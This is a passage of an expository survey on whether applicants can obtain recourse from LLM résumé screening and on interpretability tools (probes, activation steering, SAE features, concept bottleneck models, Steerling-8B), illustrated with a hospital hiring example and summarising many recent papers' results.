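*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) varies how a CV is presented while keeping the candidate's qualifications the same. Its benchmark presents each of 102 candidates in five ways: bullet points, wordier text, continuous prose, language polished by AI, and text with the kind of layout errors that occur when software extracts it from a file. Of the 510 versions, 505 passed an automatic check that the qualifications had not changed. If a model invites a candidate on one version and rejects her on another, she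 can get a different outcome by rewriting her CV, without misstating her qualifications. She also has good grounds to contest the rejection, since the hospital rejected her over something unrelated to payroll.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) changes the qualifications on a résumé. For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave one résumé an average score of 72.0 over 20 runs. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three additional preferred ones. But the paper also found that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation to shortlist the candidate, so an applicant could gain qualifications, raise her score and still be rejected. When comparing two résumés, all four tested models picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second, and applicants can't control the order.

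### Searching through changes a person could make

If the facts are in a table, a program can search for changes that respect limits on what a person can do. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the changes, but an ordinary classifier makes the decision. The program rejects proposals that break the limits, runs the classifier on the rest, and shows the language model which earlier proposals succeeded. The search builds on promising proposals while still exploring alternatives.

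With 30 calls to the language model for each person, Tabei's method found an average of 75 distinct ways to get the desired decision, compared with 21 for the older program DiCE. Both found at least one option for nearly all of the 400 people. But the options from Tabei's method changed 4.2 facts on average, compared with about two for DiCE, and its search took 232 seconds per person, compared with one second for DiCE. The payroll applicant would probably prefer a few options with two changes each to 75 options with about four changes each.

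Every option that Tabei's program returns has passed the classifier, which is a strong guarantee because the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. If the hospital's language model made the decision instead, the program would have to test each option repeatedly because the model's answers can vary. Tabei's search used about 127 classifier checks per person, so repeating each check 20 times would take roughly 2,500 runs of the hospital's model per person.

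Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, study a language model that does make the decision. The prompt contains a set *E* of past cases with their outcomes, followed by the new case *x*, and the model predicts the outcome from these examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The decision rule is

*f_E*(*x*) = LLM(*E*, *x*)

so replacing the examples can change both the decision and what the person should do about it, even if the model itself stays the same.

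Dong and colleagues prove two results about whether recourse exists, using a simplified linear model. If features have no upper or lower limits, one changeable feature is enough to give everyone recourse. If features have limits and at least one can't change, some people may have no recourse. Real applicants are in the latter situation, because nobody can raise their income forever. With enough examples, the best change *a* also satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − *p*:

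‖*a*‖² ≤ 2 ln(4/*p*) · [ *A* + *B*/*N* + *K*√(ln(2*d*/*p*)/*M*) + smaller terms ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *M* is the number of examples in the prompt, *N* is the number in each prompt used for training, and *A*, *B* and *K* don't depend on *M* or *N*. A hospital using a finished model can control only *M*. Quadrupling *M* would halve the third term and tighten the bound. The proof covers a model with a single linear layer, so it is only a guide to what might happen in real language models.

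Their experiments used real language models and allowed up to 150 runs per person. The search averaged between 40 and 117 runs on the two tasks with reported averages. With 32 examples in the prompt, it found a change that GPT-4o accepted for 99% of people in a credit task but only 71% in a diabetes task. Some of the results give little evidence of what people could do. In a dataset on criminal reoffending, the search could change every fact except sex, so it could propose a different criminal history.

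The order of the examples also mattered for one of the language models, Qwen3-4B. On the reoffending data, the search succeeded for everyone when the prompt contained a balanced set of examples. It succeeded for only half of the people when the researchers listed all the examples with one outcome first, but listing the other outcome first did not lower the success rate. An applicant can't see the examples or their order, so the hospital would have to run the search for her, using the same prompt it will use when she reapplies.

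## Experiments that read and steer concepts inside a model

A developer, unlike the applicant or the recruiter, can usually steer a model by changing its internals. But even when a probe accurately detects a concept in a model's activations, weakening what it detects often fails to reduce the concept's influence on the output. Several groups have found this since 2025, mostly in small open models. For example, the developer of the hospital's screening model might train a probe that detects employment gaps in CVs from the model's activations without error. Weakening what the probe detects might still not make gaps count for less.

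### Where a steering direction comes from

As described earlier, steering changes a layer's activations from *x* to *x* + *Nv*, with a negative strength *N* if the aim is to weaken the concept. The hard part is finding the direction *v*. A developer who has trained a probe can use the weights that the classifier learned. A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

*v* = (mean of *x* when the concept is present) − (mean of *x* when it is absent)

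An SAE provides a direction for each feature, which is what the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. To steer with a feature, the developer increases its strength and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer. A direction can also come from the model's output stage, where each token in the vocabulary has a direction that makes the model more likely to produce it. For example, subtracting the direction for "No" from the direction for "Yes" gives a direction that pushes the model towards agreement.

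Probes, mean differences and SAE features all start from the activations seen when a concept is present, but the model's later layers may not use that information. TalkTuner, for example, uses separate probes for reading concepts and for controlling the model.

### A perfect detector that steers badly

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured how much detecting a concept inside a model can differ from steering that concept. They worked mainly with Gemma 2-2B, a small open model whose activations at each layer are lists of 2,304 numbers.

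The researchers began with an easy case, in which the model always wrapped its answer in the marks that set off computer code when asked for JSON, a standard data format. They took the output direction for an opening brace, which starts clean JSON, and subtracted the direction for those marks. They could use the resulting direction to tell wrapped answers from clean ones. Adding it at a strength of 3.5 also removed the marks from all the model's answers to 32 arithmetic questions, and the answers were all still correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

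The researchers then asked the model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. It made up an answer about 70% of the time, even though a probe on its activations separated invented entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.000). One SAE feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused to answer, and reduced the number of correct answers about real entities by two. The mean difference in activations also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. A detecting direction built from the output vocabulary worked better, cutting made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

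To compare the direction that detects with the direction that produces a refusal, Galeone and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

cos *θ* = (*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (‖*v*₁‖ ‖*v*₂‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.12 between the vocabulary-based detector's direction and the refusal direction, so a step along the detector's direction moves the activations about an eighth as far towards refusal as an equal step along the refusal direction. The cosine between the mean difference and the refusal direction was −0.06, so a step along the mean difference moves the activations very slightly away from refusal.

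How the model turns activations into words partly explains this. Near the end of its computation on the Norlandia question, the model predicts "Nor" far more strongly than anything else, because it is about to copy the name from the question. The part of the activations unrelated to detection, mostly this copying, was typically about 12 times as large as the detecting part. When the researchers removed the detecting part, the prediction hardly changed.

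They repaired some of the damage by rotating the detecting direction towards refusal:

*v*(*θ*) = cos *θ* · *v*₁ + sin *θ* · *v*⊥

Here *v*₁ is the detecting direction and *v*⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. They chose a rotation of 15 degrees and tested it on 115 new questions:

| Questions | Desired response | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities with obviously fake names | Refusal | 40% | 73% |
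| Invented facts that sound plausible | Refusal | 13% | 60% |
| Well-known real facts | Correct answer | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real facts | Correct answer | 100% | 95% |
| Real entities with fake-sounding names | Correct answer | 60% | 60% |

This is a large improvement with a small downside, but the rotation may not account for all of it. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model refused 80% to 90% of the time at every angle from 0 (no rotation) to 90 degrees, compared with 60% without steering. The larger test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so the unrotated direction might have done nearly as well.

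Galeone and colleagues tested whether a developer could calculate the angle from a model's weights to predict whether a detector would also steer, and they warn against relying on it. In the JSON case, the angle was zero only because they used one vector for both detection and steering. When they built a separate detector from the activations, it was nearly at right angles to the steering direction there too, even though the behavior was easy to steer. Detection also has no single direction, since the two detectors of invented entities had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. Llama 3.2-1B, whose cosine was a similar 0.20, refused every question about invented entities without any steering.

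The two behaviors did differ in how well the direction that steers each one also detects it. The JSON direction detected its behavior almost perfectly, while the refusal direction reached an AUROC of only about 0.7. But a developer has to steer the model and check its output to learn which direction steers.

### Information that the output doesn't use

The gap between reading a concept and steering it also appears in other models and tasks. Most steering methods choose a layer partly by where a probe reads the concept best, but *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes are most accurate at the 27th layer and steering is most effective at the 20th. A concept may be present at a layer but affect the choice of words only after later layers transform it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) advises that steering at such a layer is unlikely to work.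 Some readable information may never affect the output at all, so *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

Steering can even move a probe's reading as intended without producing a good answer. *RAPTOR* (2026) therefore checked the two separately. It set the steering strength to move the reading to almost 0 or almost 1, which nearly always worked, and then used a language model to judge the resulting text.

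*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports experiments in which probes found near-perfect knowledge inside a model, but current methods of intervening could not reliably turn that knowledge into correct answers. The paper concludes that monitoring a model's internals and stepping in when it goes wrong offers weaker guarantees than people commonly assume. Detection is still useful to someone who has another way to act. A probe that recognises invented entities could flag an answer for a person to check, and the hospital could use a probe for employment gaps to choose which rejected CVs a recruiter should read again.

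### Why a direction works in one context and not another

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer the most detailed account of when a direction will steer. They show that for a small push along *v*, the change in a concept's probability is approximately

*σ*(*Jv*) · *σ*(*r*) · corr(*r*, *Jv*)

Here *J* describes how a small change in the activations changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, and *r* is a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations *σ* and the correlation weight each token by its current probability under the model.

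The term *σ*(*Jv*), which the researchers call capacity, measures how much the push changes the output, whatever the change is. Few directions have much capacity. They estimate that the number of directions the output is sensitive to is only about 1% of the number of dimensions in the activations.

The responsiveness term, *σ*(*r*), equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when *p* is one half and about 0.03 when *p* is one in a thousand. If the hospital's model is almost certain to write "reject" and gives "invite" a probability of one in a thousand, a small push towards "invite" has about a sixteenth of the effect it would have on a borderline CV.

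The correlation, called alignment, shows whether the push favors the concept's tokens or unrelated ones. When it is negative, the push suppresses the concept it was meant to strengthen.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. The best direction for a concept also differed greatly between texts, so a direction that worked on the developer's sample CVs might do nothing on another CV, or make the result worse.

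The researchers used these results to restrict each probe to the directions with the highest capacity. This raised the median steering score by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), but lowered detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. The simple mean difference often steered about as well as the restricted probes, so a developer who only wants to steer may not need them.

### SAE features that read and SAE features that write

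To pass the advantage test, steering has to beat a plain instruction in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that makes this comparison. Each method has to work a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into answers to ordinary requests. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

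3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating the word "apple". On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07 and SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Many researchers took this as evidence that SAE features are poor tools for steering.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. People usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but some features mainly respond to the input, while others mainly affect the output. Arad and colleagues score each feature on both roles, using the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if the model converted it straight into words. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

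To get the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. They find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's predictions and calculate

*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is how much amplifying the feature increases *P*. It is close to 1 if amplification makes the model almost certain to produce one of the feature's own tokens.

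One feature in the study responds strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". Amplifying another feature, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features with high input scores were mostly in the early layers and those with high output scores in the later ones, and few features scored high on both.

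Arad and colleagues dropped the SAE features with output scores below 0.1, which raised the average AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over their own rerun without selection. The scores with selection are about three times those originally reported in AxBench for SAE features, but part of that difference is due to the higher scores in the rerun. The average with selection also excludes every concept whose feature fell below the threshold, while the other methods were scored on all concepts. A developer who needs one particular concept may find that no suitable feature exists.

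Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were also part of the problem. They replaced labels written by a language model with tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to a model's weights. Adding the output score of Arad and colleagues helped only modestly.

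Both studies show that SAE features can steer a model, but not that a developer who starts with a concept can usually find a feature for it, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with features and looked for labels that fitted. They also found that prompting still worked better than feature steering, which they describe as "controlled damage" to the model and consider more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

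### Better steering against a plain instruction

Steering works better when researchers train the direction specifically to steer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, used pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. They trained a single vector so that adding it to the activations made the answer with the concept more likely, and removing its direction from them made the other answer more likely. The table compares their method with the others on Gemma-2-9B. LoReFT also edits the activations, but its learned edit depends on the input.

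| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained on pairs (Wu and colleagues) | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, selected (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The trained vector beat prompting in one test, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B (0.756 against 0.698). On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the largest model that Wu and colleagues tested, prompting scored 1.547, the vector 1.269, and LoRA trained on the same pairs 0.982.

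The hospital would want to weaken a concept rather than add one. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of suppression by asking for text about a concept while using either a prompt or a vector to keep the concept out. Prompting again did better on the largest model, scoring 1.258 against the vector's 1.031.

A finer benchmark helps to explain why steering usually loses. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built SteerEval, which sets goals at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the model should express a general quality such as autonomy. At the middle level, it should do so in a certain way, for example by describing choices as its own. At the most detailed level, it has to use a particular expression, such as "self-authored". Ratings run from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B across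 goals for personality, sentiment and language:

| Level of detail | Prompting | Mean difference | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| How to express it | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Which expression to use | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Steering works as well as a plain instruction on broad goals, but on the most detailed ones the mean difference fails almost completely, and even the trained vector does much worse than the instruction. The pattern was similar on two other models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues did not include fine-tuning, so SteerEval can't show whether it would handle detailed goals better.

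An employer's instructions are often detailed. The hospital might want the model to ignore gaps for parental leave or illness but still notice when someone's bookkeeping certificate has lapsed. A recruiter can write that in a sentence, but steering with a single direction for "employment gap" can only strengthen or weaken the whole concept.

Both benchmarks score a model's text rather than its decisions, which are what the hospital cares about. A screening model could stop mentioning employment gaps in its explanations but keep rejecting people who have them. Arad and colleagues' output score has the same limitation, because it favors features that make a model talk about a concept and could miss one that changes the decision. To find out whether steering made gaps count for less, the developer would have to compare decisions on pairs of CVs with and without a gap, first with steering and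 then with a plain instruction.

### What steering does to everything else

Steering may change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the concept. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that picks SAE features to match a plain-language request. They asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects while trying to make them behave in 14 ways, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer showed the requested behavior.

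| Method | 8B model: behavior | 8B model: exam accuracy | 70B model: behavior | 70B model: exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 64% | 3.09 | 86% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66% | 3.11 | 87% |
| Feature steering | 3.34 | 46% | 3.57 | 73% |
| Both | 3.86 | 53% | 3.33 | 79% |

Feature steering changed the models' behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. The answers also became harder to follow. On a five-point coherence scale, the smaller model scored 4.6 with prompting and 2.2 with steering. The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviors. The smaller model got 61% of its answers right when steered to be concise, but only 25% when steered to be educational. Prompting for the same behaviors did not reduce accuracy on average, so most of the loss must come from the steering rather than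 the behaviors.

Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool at its default strength, and a gentler setting might have done less harm. On SteerEval, stronger steering generally expressed the concept better but eventually made the model worse at following requests and writing fluently. Moderate strengths gave the best balance. Gentle steering can also look safe because it does very little. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a range of strengths that barely affected a model's exam results, but Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that this test did not show whether the features had their intended effect within that range.

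Results on model size are mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost less accuracy than the small one, which suggests that larger models may tolerate steering better. But Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2-9B resisted the steering that had worked on the 2B version, although the angle between the directions for detecting and refusing was almost the same in both. None of these experiments used a frontier model. Because stronger models tend to follow instructions better, steering may become less likely to outperform a plain instruction as models improve.

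### Labels that don't match what a feature does

A developer who searches a list of SAE features for "employment gap" has to trust the labels. Ronge and colleagues examined whether that trust is justified, using publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They first confirmed that the method can work. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and when they amplified it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favorite drink. A feature for regret and sadness turned cheerful openings into gloomy stories.

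Other labels had errors that only further tests revealed. One feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for exposure to hazards also responded to exposure in photography. One feature with a label about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens, so the label was nearly meaningless.

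Features with the same label sometimes behaved differently. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects when amplified. Within one layer, the researchers found five coffee features with slightly different labels, such as "coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". They chose ten terms to suit each label, but the features did not reliably respond most to the terms chosen for their own label.

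Even a well-labeled feature may not have the expected effect at every steering strength. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Amplifying a tennis feature by a factor of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a factor of 2. Someone who tried only the lower setting might conclude that the feature was unrelated to tennis.

These cases show why a label is weak evidence for a complaint, though Ronge and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are. Suppose the hospital's auditor finds that a feature labeled "employment gap" was strongly active on a rejected CV. The feature might respond to gaps between jobs, but it might also respond to the word "gap" itself, which could appear in a mention of a gap year or of the clothing retailer Gap. The auditor could check by running the model on CVs that contain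 the word but show no break in employment, and on others that show a break but don't use the word. Even if the label passed that check, the auditor would still need to weaken the feature and see whether the decision changed.

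## Experiments on models built around named concepts

In the SAE experiments, another language model guessed at names for the features after training. A developer can instead choose named concepts first and build the model so that its predictions depend on them. This is meant to build recourse into the model. If a CV can affect a decision only through concepts such as "employment gap", then editing a concept should change the decision in a way that anyone can predict. Experiments only partly support this. Models often carry information that the named concepts don't cover, and some edits create combinations of values that were absent from the training data.

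### How an edit to a bottleneck works

In symbols, the two stages of a concept bottleneck model are:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The encoder *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept estimates *ĉ*, usually between 0 and 1, and the predictor *f* turns that list into the output *ŷ*. Training minimises

*L*(task) + *λ* · *L*(concepts)

where the first term measures errors in the output, the second measures errors in the concept estimates, and *λ* sets how much the second counts. To edit concept *i*, an overseer replaces its estimate with a value *v* and reruns the second stage. If that stage is a weighted sum, the score changes by *wᵢ*(*v* − *ĉᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is the concept's weight.

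Suppose the hospital's model starts each applicant at 1 point and invites anyone whose total is above 0. The payroll applicant's total is −1.3:

| Concept | Estimate | Weight | Points | Edit | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 0.9 | −3 | −2.7 | Set to 0 | 1.4 |
| Recent payroll software | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 | Set to 1 | −0.5 |
| Certificate | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 | Set to 1 | 0.5 |

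If the model misread a date and the applicant worked throughout, a recruiter can set the gap to 0, which changes the model's decision to an invitation. The table also shows that the certificate would get her an interview, while the software course would raise her score but leave her rejected. The certificate will help only if the encoder detects it on her new CV.

### Leakage

The arithmetic assumes that each number measures only the concept it is named after. Suppose that hospital experience predicts success in the job but is not one of the named concepts. During training, the model could learn to estimate the gap at 0.9 for most people who have one and at 0.6 for those who also have hospital experience. Both numbers round to "has a gap", so the concept estimates look accurate. A recruiter then checks the CV of an applicant whose gap estimate is 0.6 and whose total is 0.3, confirms the gap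 and sets the value to 1. The edit is accurate, but it removes the information about her hospital experience, so her total falls to −0.9 and the model rejects her.

Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms by means of mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In task leakage, the estimate reveals more about the right answer than the true concept does:

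*I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*)

Leakage between concepts occurs when a model's estimate of one concept reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value would. Researchers described two related problems in image models in 2021. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, one group showed that an accurate concept estimate may depend on parts of a picture unrelated to the concept, and another showed that graded values such as 0.6 let the model's second stage pick up extra information.

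*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts alone. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which requires each slot to contain its concept but not to exclude anything else.

One remedy is to restrict concept values to 0 and 1, which leaves little room for hidden information but lowers accuracy. Another is to penalise surplus information during training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), image models trained with such a penalty became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, while models restricted to 0 and 1 started with far lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections. A tighter bottleneck also makes mistaken corrections more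 harmful. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the models that gained more from correct edits also lost more from incorrect ones, so a recruiter who misread a CV would do more damage by editing such a model's concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping, because a list of named concepts is rarely complete. For example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles if nobody gave it the concept "scales". On bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list was short. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting information leak but training the model to predict well once someone has corrected every concept.

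### Correcting only some of the concepts

People are unlikely to check every concept in a model with hundreds of them, so Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. They trained models to recognise 200 bird species, giving each model 50 named concepts and an extra channel for unnamed information. They then replaced the concept estimates with the true values one at a time, in 512 random orders.

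Training for the fully corrected case worked as intended once all 50 values were right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some earlier point was higher than with no corrections at all. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty that applies whenever one more correction makes the prediction worse:

average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

The penalty reduced the share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Both shares include any increase in error, however small, and the average worst increase fell from an already slight 0.0054 to 0.0004. The problem was worse when the named concepts left out more of what mattered for the task.

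Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm largely to combinations of values that were absent from the second stage's training data. In the hospital's case, a recruiter might set "employment gap" to 0 but leave "months since last job" at 24. No real CV has both values, so the model could not have learned how to handle them together. Recourse theory has a similar problem when a search changes one fact but not the others that depend on it.

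### Concept bottlenecks in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the design to text on a large scale. To classify restaurant and shop reviews, they had ChatGPT list concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A second model scored how similar each training text was to each concept, and they trained the concept layer to predict these scores. A weighted sum of the layer's outputs determined the class. On Yelp reviews the model reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same data.

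Part of that accuracy came from a correction step that sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. For example, a happy customer's review that mentions high prices gets a zero for "overpriced", so the concept comes to mean something closer to "overpriced, according to an unhappy customer". Because the step uses the correct class to adjust the concept labels, it appears to introduce task leakage. It raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average over four datasets.

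Sun and colleagues tested an edit by removing "overpriced" from the finished model, reasoning that ideas of a fair price differ between people and places. This changed the predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of those reviews as saying something was overpriced, so the edit mostly affected the intended cases. It detected no clear complaint about price in the other 21%. Many of the customers probably meant their reviews to be negative, in which case the new predictions are wrong.

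Generating text requires far more concepts than anyone can list, so for that task Sun and colleagues placed an unnamed layer beside the named one. The model could then generate text without using the named layer. To prevent this, they used adversarial training: they trained a classifier to predict the named concepts from the unnamed layer, while training the unnamed layer to keep those predictions no better than chance. They steered the model, built on Llama 3 8B, by setting one concept to 100 and the rest to 0, then used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the intended class.

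| Texts | Classes | Success with adversarial training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| Movie reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% |

A layer of named concepts is therefore not enough to give an overseer control, because without the extra training much of the relevant information bypassed it. The concepts tested were only the datasets' own classes, such as "sport" or "business", which are much broader than an employment gap. Sun and colleagues also treated the ordinary fine-tuned Llama as unsteerable, although simply asking it for sports news might have worked too.

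### Steerling-8B

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which its developer, Guide Labs, described in August 2026. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report how they built and tested it. The results below are the developer's own, and a language model graded the steered text.

Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, and the team grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and description. A trained annotator then labeled the training data, over a trillion tokens. Steerling learns to fill in hidden words in blocks of 64 tokens, and just before it chooses a word it splits its internal activity into three parts:

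*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The first part, *k̂*, is the sum of the named concepts that are active. The second, *û*, is the sum of unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, of which there are three times as many. The third, *ε*, is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score of any word *y* splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = *k̂* · *W_y* + *û* · *W_y* + *ε* · *W_y*

where *W_y* is the model's list of weights for that word. Suppose the word "reject" scores 5, with 3 points from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If "employment gap" supplies 2 of the 3 named points, removing its contribution lowers the score to 3. No estimation is involved, which is an advantage over the methods that interpret an ordinary model afterwards.

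But a concept's name can be inaccurate even when its effect on the output is calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation would be correct, but the label would leave out part of the reason for the output. The payroll applicant, who coaches a women's football team, could read that "sports" counted against her and not suspect that her gender did.

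The unnamed parts are also large enough to matter. After instruction training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to each word's score, and a remainder outside both accounted for 11%. The 89% figure doesn't separate out the named concepts, which are the only ones an applicant could read. Guide Labs tried removing the remainder but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. Instruction training, which prepares the model to answer people's requests, also made the named and unnamed parts harder to separate, increasing their overlap from 1.55 to 2.86 on a measure where lower is better.

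### What the design costs in performance

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, using different amounts of computing power. The layer slightly changed how performance improved with computing power, and Madsen and colleagues found no sign of a penalty that grows with model size. The layer's share of the parameters falls as models grow, to about 4% in Steerling.

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged about 58%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%, but they had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five similar models averaged about 45%. Differences in data and computing power may explain much of this, so the small matched models are better evidence of how much the concept layer itself reduces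 performance. Still, a hospital choosing among finished models would give up some capability in exchange for the named concepts.

### How well steering works in Steerling

An overseer steers Steerling by adding a concept's direction to the activations at several layers. The model already uses this direction to choose words, unlike a probe's direction. Guide Labs tested 72 randomly chosen concepts and had the grader rate each text from 0 to 2 for quality and for how strongly it expressed the concept.

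| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it produced worse text and had a lower overall score. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't respond properly to injected concepts because its training hadn't included any.

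They therefore included practice in the next stage of training, injecting concepts at the words that express them and training the model to activate each concept and favor related words. In a shorter run that isolated the effect of this practice, the harmonic mean rose from 1.09 to 1.19, text quality improved and exam scores barely changed. The exam scores don't show that this method avoids the sharp fall in accuracy that Sprejer and colleagues found when they gave exams with steering switched on, because these exams tested only whether the practice had damaged the model.

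The final steering score of 1.15 is about the same as the prompting score from the earlier version of the model. The later version may well follow prompts better too, so the table doesn't show that steering passes the advantage test. The harmonic means also come from average ratings, which hide texts that did well on one scale and badly on the other. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text first, the final score was 0.96.

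All these scores come from adding a concept, whereas the hospital would want to suppress one. Simply subtracting a concept also promotes any word that points away from it. Subtracting the concept of academic and commercial publishing, for example, favored unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore combines a push away from the concept inside the model with a filter that makes only the words the concept promotes less likely. If "employment gap" hurts applicants by making "invite" less likely, the filter would not undo that effect, and any improvement would have to come from the push.

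### When the concept readings are right and the text is wrong

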